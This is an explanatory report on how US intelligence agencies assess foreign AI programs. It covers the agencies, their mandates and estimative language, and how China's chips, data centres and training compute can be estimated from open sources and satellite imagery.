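# How US intelligence agencies assess frontier AI and foreign AI programs

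## What do US intelligence agencies produce, and what does it mean to assess AI?

The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations that gather and analyse information about threats to the country and its interests. During the Cold War they estimated the size of Soviet missile forces. They now also follow other countries' artificial intelligence (AI) programs, especially China's. Most of their conclusions are secret. The public gets a yearly report, some testimony, occasional declassified documents, and press reports citing anonymous officials.

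The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence community. ODNI's *Members of the IC* groups the community's 18 members by their place in government. ODNI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) are independent agencies. Nine organisations belong to the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and other signals, and the intelligence branches of the five military services. The remaining seven belong to other departments, such as the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Jay Clayton has been Director of National Intelligence since August 2026. In October he also took on AI policy at the White House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

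### From a question to a judgment

Suppose an official on the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and security policy, wants to know whether a Chinese company will release an AI model as good as the best American one within a year. The question would go through the six steps of the "intelligence cycle" described in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works*: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

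During planning, the people who coordinate work on the subject talk to the official, check what information the agencies already have, and work out what is missing. The conversation matters a good deal with AI because "as good as" could mean equal scores on a public test or equal usefulness to an army, and a model might achieve one without the other.

Collection is the gathering of information, and the agencies recognise six kinds: human sources, intercepted signals, imagery, geospatial analysis (imagery combined with geographic data), measurement of a target's physical traces, and open sources (anything publicly available). For the Chinese model, they might collect an engineer's account, an intercepted call between executives, a satellite picture of a data centre and the company's technical papers. Specialists then process this raw material by translating the call, interpreting the picture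 and writing up the engineer's account so that someone new to the case can follow it.

An analyst can write from one kind of collection or from everything available. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* calls the second approach "all-source" work. An all-source analyst would compare the engineer's account with the satellite picture, note what neither covers and ask the collectors for more. The finished paper goes back to the official, whose next question starts the cycle again. In practice the steps overlap, and evaluation of whether the paper was accurate, timely and useful goes on throughout.

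So far the judgment belongs to a single agency, and another agency may read the same evidence differently. The National Intelligence Council, a body within ODNI, produces a view for the whole community. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *National Intelligence Council*, its members are senior analysts and experts from the public and private sectors, whom the director appoints and can remove at will. The Council must include dissenting agencies' views in its estimates. It may also hire outside experts by contract, which is useful because private companies hold so much of the knowledge about AI.

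### The Estimate, the threat assessment and the Daily Brief

The Council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the agencies on one question. *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide from the Congressional Research Service, describes the process. The Council circulates terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it together, which can take a long time. The heads of the relevant agencies and the director then consider it. An agency that still disagrees can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the House and Senate intelligence committees.

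Coordination has drawbacks. John McLaughlin, who oversaw the process as deputy head of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters the judgments down. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials found that Estimates mostly compile what the same analysts have already written. Agencies' interests can also influence the judgments, for instance when a judgment about a foreign threat bears on the size of US forces. ODNI's *How We Work* notes that every agency except the CIA and ODNI reports to a department that makes policy. Still, the procedure reveals disagreements that policymakers need to see.

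The Congressional Research Service also found that Estimates are most valuable when they draw on sensitive collection or on trends that outsiders know little about. On broad subjects, such as how China will develop over 20 years, academic experts may do just as well. By that reasoning, an Estimate on what a Chinese laboratory is hiding would be worth more than one on the future of AI.

Estimates are usually classified, though the government sometimes publishes their key judgments, as it did in December 2007 with an Estimate on Iran's nuclear program. The annual threat assessment is public by law. A 2020 statute, printed in the U.S. Code alongside *National intelligence strategy*, requires the director to send Congress an unclassified report on worldwide threats by the first Monday in February each year. The report may have a classified annex, but only to protect sources and methods. The intelligence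 and armed services committees can call the director to testify publicly, and a closed session can follow immediately to cover what the director could not say in the open hearing.

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment came out on March 18, about six weeks after the statutory date. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the Senate intelligence committee alongside the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The National Intelligence Council prepared the text with the rest of the intelligence community. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with threats over the coming year. AI's largest effects may come later, and the lack of discussion of the 2030s does not mean the agencies expect nothing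 to happen then.

The President's Daily Brief is a classified intelligence summary that the president receives each day. Its staff belongs to ODNI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2019). New York Times reporting relayed by Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* suggests that the official who oversees the Brief still had an office there in 2026. Many other senior officials also get daily or near-daily briefings. The public can learn what the current Brief contains about AI only through leaks and recollections.

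### What "likely" means

Intelligence products express likelihood in estimative language, a small set of expressions that stand for fixed probability ranges, and rarely give a number. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended several times), sets the ranges and says analysts must use terms from one of two equivalent sets.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
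|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain |

Some of these ranges are wider than ordinary speech would suggest. "Unlikely" runs up to 45%, so an event that analysts call unlikely can have nearly even odds. "Likely" begins at 55%. The table has no term for zero or for certainty. The 2026 threat assessment states that foreign hackers will "almost certainly" keep up their attacks, which means a chance of at least 95%. It also states that al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, which is a much weaker claim. The report's passage on AI uses none of the table's terms, so readers cannot assign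 a probability to any of its claims.

A confidence level (high, moderate or low) is separate from the probability of an event. It describes how much evidence supports the judgment, how good that evidence is and how well the analysts understand the subject. One can have high confidence, for example, that a fair coin has even odds of landing heads. In the case of the Chinese model, analysts might write that the company will probably release it within a year, but that they have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on the company's own published test scores. If the engineer later handed over internal results that pointed the same way, the analysts' confidence could rise while the probability stayed the same.

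Directive 203 bars analysts from stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because senior readers kept mixing them up. But the two are not wholly independent. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper they wrote in 2019 and ODNI later released, illustrated this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and add that confidence is moderate, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because near-certainty needs strong grounds.

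The same researchers found a larger problem with the directive, which never defined the confidence levels. Agencies broadly agreed on the three labels and on the importance of good sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. Two agencies that both report moderate confidence about a Chinese laboratory may therefore mean different things.

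Other parts of Directive 203 are also relevant to AI. Analysts must distinguish what their sources reported from what they themselves assume. They must consider alternative explanations and outcomes, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects. And they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", even though AI changes so fast that avoiding them is tempting.

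### The AI terms

ODNI's 2026 assessment defines AI very broadly, as technology that lets machines simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. It defines generative AI as models that can create original content such as long texts, images and video. A drone that steers itself and a chatbot that writes software could both count as AI under the first definition, but they raise quite different intelligence problems, so narrower terms are useful.

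*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to observe from outside than researchers' ideas.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An American analyst can run and test a Chinese open-weight model without relying on spies or satellites. If the company keeps its best model on its own servers, the analyst can at most test it through whatever service the company offers. If the company hasn't released the model, the analyst needs other sources to learn about it.

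*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, which is a particular problem for estimative language. In "China will probably reach AGI by 2030," the word "probably" means odds of 55 to 80%, but two readers could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether it was AGI.

Intelligence documents also discuss AI as a tool. ODNI's 2026 assessment mentions that AI helps analysts make sense of immense datasets. How well agencies use AI is a separate question from how well they understand AI development abroad. An agency could have excellent software for summarising intercepted calls and still know very little about the work inside a Beijing laboratory.

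### Capability, progress and power

People who argue publicly about intelligence on AI tend to conflate three questions that each need a different kind of evidence: what AI can do now, how far a foreign program has progressed, and how AI would affect the balance of power between states.

Assessing what AI can do now is largely a technical matter. Anyone with access to a model can test it, regardless of who built it, so secrecy is an obstacle only when a developer has not released its best system. The 2026 assessment touches on current capabilities when it reports that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars.

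How far a foreign AI program has advanced depends on its people, chips, money and organisation. One impressive model is not enough to judge this, since the company may have used its last chips on that model or may have a better one in reserve. ODNI's judgment that China is the most capable competitor of the United States is an assessment of this kind. ODNI also judges that China aims to displace the United States as the world's leader in AI by 2030, but that is a judgment about intentions, and a government can hold an ambition for years without making much progress.

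Assessing AI's effect on the balance of power is harder still. An analyst who knew exactly how many months China trailed the United States would still have to judge whether armies and industries could put the better models to use, and whether the lead would last long enough to matter. ODNI is making this kind of judgment when it writes that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and no test of a model could confirm it.

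National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal product, also do not usually compare US and foreign capabilities. The Congressional Research Service explained that they deal with foreign developments and are not "net assessments", which make that comparison. It gave an example from late 1990, when intelligence assessments, though not an Estimate, predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising the war largely for that reason, but the ground war was over in days. A former committee staff member blamed the lack of information about the American side, saying, for example, that nobody had told the senators the plan included stealth aircraft. Judging whether China is ahead or behind in AI also requires information about US capabilities, and private companies hold much of it.

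## Which agencies study foreign AI, and who told them to?

Several offices in different US agencies share the work of assessing foreign AI. Most of them took it up after working on an older subject such as China, foreign weapons or nuclear physics. If an official asked whether a Chinese company could match the best American model within a year, each office would have a different part of the answer.

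| Office | Where it sits | What it is best placed to see |
|---|---|---|
| China Mission Center | CIA | Chinese officials' plans and their dealings with companies |
| Transnational and Technology Mission Center | CIA | The technology itself, in China and elsewhere |
| National Security Agency | Defense Department | Intercepted communications |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Defense Department | Whether foreign armed forces can put AI to use |
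| Service technical centers | Military services | How foreign weapons work, including the AI inside them |
| Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence | Energy Department | Large-scale computing and nuclear science, through the national laboratories |
| Bureau of Intelligence and Research | State Department | What foreign governments tell American diplomats |
| National Intelligence Council | ODNI | The other agencies' reporting, and where they disagree |

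William Burns, then the CIA's director, announced the China Mission Center and a technology center in October 2021. The CIA (2021) described the China Mission Center as a response to a challenge that cuts across all of its work. The technology center's remit was much wider, covering new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* adds that the technology center would focus on technological development abroad. An AI company in Beijing falls within both remits. The China specialists might know which officials pressure the company, while the technology specialists could tell whether its latest method is new or copied. Both can draw on the CIA's recruited human sources, who matter most when a company is hiding something, such as a failed training run that an engineer could describe.

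Defense Department analysts start with foreign militaries and their weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency would want to know whether Chinese units train with the new model and trust it. The military services' technical centers, such as the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, employ engineers who study foreign equipment. They could determine whether a captured drone really picks its own targets, which a company's test scores would not show.

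The Energy Department is a less obvious member of the group. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their scientists can estimate what a foreign computing cluster could do. They can also check whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice, which takes classified knowledge to recognise. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), a House bill would cut off intelligence funding to the laboratories unless they refuse entry to anyone from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran. The committee wants to keep foreign governments out, but any laboratory that still admitted visitors from these countries would lose money that helps pay for research on China.

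The State Department's bureau works close to diplomats, who hear what other governments want from an AI agreement or a chip purchase. The National Intelligence Council can ask every other office for evidence, but it has no spies or satellites of its own, so it can't see what those offices fail to collect or choose not to share.

Because so many offices study foreign AI, one agency's mistake need not spread to the others. But when they all miss something, it is hard to know whom to blame.

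### Orders from the White House

The agencies can't watch everything, so the president sets broad priorities and the Director of National Intelligence turns them into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks topics and the countries or groups they concern. The agencies use it to decide where to point satellites, which sources to recruit and how many analysts to assign. Moving Chinese AI up the ranking would take satellite time and Chinese speakers away from other targets. The rankings are classified, so outsiders have to infer AI's place from public orders.

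President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It gave White House staff and ODNI 90 days to review the framework so that it would do more to identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. This instruction mainly concerns spies inside American companies, and only secondarily the progress of Chinese ones. The 90 days ran out two days after Donald Trump took office. By then Trump had revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the memorandum, and he soon told officials to review everything done under that order, which put the memorandum's future in doubt. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the intelligence committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, would still have the NSA use computing resources provided under a section of the revoked order.

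The Trump administration gave its own instruction in July 2025, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens with a call from Trump for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials can't judge whether the United States has that without knowing what its rivals have, and the plan recommends collecting intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the partners in this work as the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The center can test open-weight models, but it is outside the intelligence community and has no spies or intercepts to tell it about unreleased ones.

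A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the instruction because of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. The researcher wrote that many policymakers seemed to be caught off guard, although some open sources had discussed the company's importance months before. This is good evidence that the warning did not reach the people who needed it, but weaker evidence that the agencies missed DeepSeek, since they may have covered it in classified papers that few people read.

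Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the agencies have carried out the instruction, because most of the results would be secret. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the writing of the plan. In January 2026, six months after the plan came out, the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking how that office was coordinating the work with other agencies.

### Orders from Congress

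Congress attaches instructions to the intelligence authorization act, the yearly law that approves the agencies' funding. Recent acts and bills contain many instructions about AI. Most concern how the agencies should use AI themselves or protect American AI from theft, and very few are about assessing what foreign laboratories can do.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes the 2026 intelligence act, added to the 2025 act's section on the NSA's AI security center. The NSA must now write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. It must identify the parts of the AI supply chain and development process that "would contribute to progress made by nation-state adversaries on advanced artificial intelligence" if those states obtained them. The NSA can't do that well without knowing what foreign laboratories lack, so Congress has in effect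 asked for a partial assessment of foreign AI as part of the guidance.

The same law requires the director to have DeepSeek's application removed from intelligence systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. Without those exceptions, analysts would have a harder time judging DeepSeek's software because they could not run it on their own systems.

The 2026 act calls for two full assessments, known as National Intelligence Estimates, on China's advances in biotechnology and on the Western Hemisphere. None of its section headings mentions an Estimate on Chinese AI or AGI. The committees may have requested one secretly, since they also wrote a classified annex that sets out their directions in detail.

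The nearest public mandate on AGI went to the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise text of the 2026 defence bill required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence leaders to study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Its members will presumably want intelligence on foreign AGI projects, but they run the armed forces and cannot replace the National Intelligence Council. They also have a stake in what such intelligence concludes, because a forecast of foreign AGI could justify new military programs.

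The Senate's bill for 2027 comes closer to requiring regular judgments about Chinese AI. The National Intelligence Council would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology or the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. In the bill, AI technology covers American model weights, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The president and the intelligence committees would receive a "comprehensive analysis" of the risks.

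Each assessment would have to cover the buyer's export controls and its ties to China and Russia. It would also have to estimate how the American lead in frontier AI, especially over China and Russia, would change if the technology spread beyond the buyer. The Council would need up-to-date knowledge of China's progress to do this properly. Each assessment would also have to cover whether the agencies and American companies could detect a leak in close to real time, so the agencies would have to tell Congress how much they can detect.

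The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the committee made the proposal because it was "unaware of any formal mechanism" for giving the president and Congress such an assessment before an important export. The committee also noted that Congress already requires intelligence assessments for comparable exports, and that a mistaken sale of AI technology is hard to reverse. Its members approved the whole bill 14 to 3.

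The argument is strong for a large sale of chips to a country with close ties to Beijing, but much weaker for routine trade. The provision has no exemption for small orders or close allies, so the Council might have to write many assessments, and each exporter would have to wait at least three months. Analysts with that many assessments to write would be tempted to reuse the same paragraphs about China.

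Another part of the Senate bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The Republican senators who explained the change were thinking of domestic terrorism and did not mention AI. But the change could make it harder for analysts to compare Chinese AI laboratories with American ones, because they would have a weaker claim that studying an American laboratory was intelligence work.

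### A job that may be vacant

Congress has also given several AI tasks to the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Intelligence Community. Under the 2026 act, this officer helps find AI systems that agencies can share. The act also requires this officer, or another the director picks, to set standards for testing AI models. The Senate bill would add more tasks, including setting up a process for tracking security breaches in the agencies' AI systems.

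Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, designated someone for the role. But Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that no law establishes the position and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The House bill would establish it, but the officer would mainly advise the director on AI and lead the agencies' strategy for adopting it, so filling the job would not by itself make anyone responsible for assessing China's laboratories.

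Agencies can also miss the deadlines in these laws. The 2025 act required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* complains that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". That case did not involve AI, and lawmakers could see that the group was missing. A thin classified paper on AI would be much harder to spot from outside, though the committees could read it.

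### The 2025 cuts at ODNI

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported, citing a senior ODNI official, that the office had nearly 2,000 employees when Gabbard took over in February, had about 1,500 by mid-August, and would have about 1,300 after the changes. Most of the reduction had therefore happened before the announcement.

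A drop from 2,000 to 1,300 employees is a cut of about 35%. ODNI promised in its press release to reduce "bloat" by over 40%, and its fact sheet gave the reduction as nearly 50%. Those figures may count something besides employees, such as contractors or spending. *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* (Tucker and Madhani, 2025) reported that the government expected to save more than $700 million a year. None of these figures shows how many of the cuts affected people who worked on technology or long-range questions, so the loss to AI analysis could be large or quite small.

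The clearest loss is the Strategic Futures Group, which produced *Global Trends*, a public report that looked decades ahead. Gabbard closed both the group and the External Research Council, describing them as "hubs for injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence products. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that ODNI accused the group of using *Global Trends* to push a "deep state" political agenda. Defense One (2025) quoted Gabbard calling ODNI as a whole "bloated and inefficient", alongside complaints about leaks and politicised intelligence.

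The main objection to closing the group is that the government still needs someone to think about the 2030s, and bias in a report is a reason to fix the report or replace its writers. The annual threat assessment does not meet that need because it focuses on a single year. The Congressional Research Service's findings on broad subjects suggest that academics could do some of this work, but it would be harder to replace people who took a long view and had access to secret reporting on, say, China's chip supply.

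Gabbard also broke up three specialized centers, on foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity. Their core functions were to move into the National Intelligence Council and another part of ODNI. This could help with AI, where a question about a single model may involve hacking, biology and propaganda at once, but only if the experts move with their subjects. Congress approved the closure of the proliferation and biosecurity center in the 2026 act, but it evidently wasn't sure the experts had moved, because it also demanded a report on which of the center's August 2025 staff had stayed, moved to another agency or left intelligence work.

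ODNI planned to invest in AI tools for its remaining analysts. It probably needed them, since one senior official said some of the office's technology was 20 years out of date. Better software can help an analyst read more Chinese technical papers, but someone still has to know which claims to doubt.

Congress has since moved to cut back the director's office further. The 2026 act removed the director's authority to create new national intelligence centers, so an AI center modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center would probably need its own law. The Senate's bill for 2027 would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit and authorise $568 million for the director's management account, down from about $679 million the year before, not counting classified amounts. The bill's new export assessments would fall to the Council just as it absorbs work from the centers that Gabbard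 broke up.

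## How can an agency measure a foreign AI program?

There is no direct measure of a country's progress in AI. If the National Intelligence Council had to write the export assessments in the Senate's bill, its analysts would infer a Chinese laboratory's progress from what it uses (chips, electricity, money and people) and what it produces (papers and models). Most published work of this kind comes from research groups that have no spies or intercepts. The agencies presumably know more, but how much more is secret.

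### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier AI. Researchers usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that could do the same number of operations per second.

Legal chip sales are the easiest to track because they leave customs records and company accounts, which are open sources. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. These records show where a chip went, but not who uses it. A Chinese company can usually rent chips in Malaysia legally, and customs data will count those chips as Malaysian. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington can't know how China uses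 compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Smugglers don't leave reliable records, so researchers have to start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for allegations that might be false, then scales the result up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

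The weak point of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If an agency secretly knew of, say, 50 deals from intercepts or a source inside a broker, it could get a better figure by checking how many of them had also appeared in the press or in court. But if careless smugglers are the ones who get caught by both the agency and the press or courts, that share would be too high and the estimated total would still be too low.

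Open sources can offer clues about how China obtains restricted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and other data to identify direct acquisition by universities and research institutes as one likely route for restricted Nvidia chips.

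For chips made in China, a satellite picture can show how big a factory is but not how many of its chips work. Finding that out takes a human source, stolen documents or industry gossip. An agency also has to count high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which Epoch AI considers the main limit on the Chinese company Huawei's output in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei was working through a stockpile of chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so its output was a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make. Huawei's processors also take about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

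Even so, the public estimates all put Huawei far behind. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even that figure may overstate Huawei's position. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so developers get less out of the same number of operations.

A second ChinaTalk analyst tried to check a colleague's count of China's chips by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need. The two didn't share their numbers until both had finished, and both estimates came out near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second analyst warned that they might both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

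An agency can misread an official compute total by a factor of two if it mistakes the number format. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports, from conference figures, that China had 788 EFLOPS of compute by June 2025. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, counted here on 16-bit numbers, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. An analyst who mistook it for an 8-bit figure would get 400,000, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

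### Data centres and their electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite, mainly because it has to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise one by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to work out how much heat the building can shed, which tells them roughly how much power its computers use. They then divide that figure by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server to estimate the number of chips.

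An agency can estimate a data centre's power use from its visible cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers, each with a pair of 5.5-metre fans, implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimate of the electrical power a site's computers use is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook a Microsoft building's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also fails for some Amazon buildings, which have no visible cooling fans but can house tens of thousands of chips.

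Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia through a series of images. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was finished, and coloured blurs over its cooling fans indicated that they were turning. In March 2026 water vapour hung over that building but not over a second one, which still had a crane above it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August, which brought the estimate for the site to 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

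The power figure comes fairly directly from the pictures. The chip figure depends on a guess about which Huawei models are inside, because some models do more operations than others with the same electricity. At another site in the same region, where the researchers assumed only the newer of the two chips they think Horinger uses, they estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents from 221 megawatts. At that ratio, Horinger would have about 95,000. Pictures don't show who is using the chips either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips at this second site "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

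Electricity statistics can help an agency assess places that nobody has photographed closely. Data services in the city of Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85% on a year earlier, according to local statistics cited in Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 megawatts. The total includes ordinary web hosting as well as AI, so it can show growth across the city but not the size of any one company's project.

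An agency needs to check company announcements against satellite images. Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. A Chinese company could have similar reasons to exaggerate its progress, or could understate it to avoid attention from American export officials.

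Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The database relies heavily on local building and pollution permits, which are often public in the United States but harder to find elsewhere. An intelligence agency can choose when to image a site with its own satellites and can intercept calls about it, so it should do better than Epoch in China, though no public figures show how much better.

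### How much calculation could a laboratory do?

An analyst who has an estimate of a laboratory's chips can work out how large a model it could train. The analyst multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the training run achieves (its utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

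Take 20,000 chips that each do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The analyst would be lucky to know any of these inputs exactly.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Total operations | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

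The high total is about 14 times the low one. The chip count contributes a factor of 4, the length of the run a factor of 2 and utilisation a factor of 1.8. Both totals assume the same chip speed, but that speed depends on whether the laboratory trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. If the analyst doesn't know which it uses, the ratio doubles to almost 29.

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. If the three errors are independent, and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the total should usually fall between roughly 2 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶. But a laboratory that hides chips may well hide the length of its training runs too, and then the errors would all be in the same direction.

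Cooling equipment and customs records help only with the chip count. Moving fans or power readings may show how long the machines were busy, but a cluster also draws power and gives off heat when it is answering customers' questions rather than training a model. Utilisation can't be observed from outside, so an analyst would have to learn it from an engineer, an intercepted message or a company's technical paper.

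Whether a factor of 14 is tolerable depends on what the agency wants to know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. The four proposals that specify a limit put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Every total in the table is above the two lower limits and below the two higher ones, so even this rough estimate would show which of the four the laboratory had exceeded. It would be of little use for judging whether the laboratory's model was slightly better or worse than an American one.

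Even an exact compute figure wouldn't establish how capable a model is, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. If the laboratory found a training method that needed half as many operations, its 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model that used to take about 1.1 × 10²⁶, with no change in its chips or electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such progress to keep lowering the compute that dangerous abilities require, but they give no rate. An analyst would have to estimate one separately for a laboratory whose best methods may be secret. The laboratory could also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

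National totals are an even worse measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could have very different capabilities if one concentrated its chips in a single laboratory and the other spread them among hundreds of companies.

### Money and people

Company accounts, government budgets, procurement notices and bank transfers show what an organisation is willing to pay for, sometimes years before a building goes up. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That suggests a much smaller budget, but a parent company can fund a laboratory from its shopping or advertising profits, and the state can supply land and power cheaply. Announced investments are an even less reliable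 guide to spending. By the end of 2025, Ulanqab had attracted 84 data centre projects with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), but such a total can include buildings that nobody will finish.

Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese laboratory that has to rely on them might get half as many chips as an American one with the same budget.

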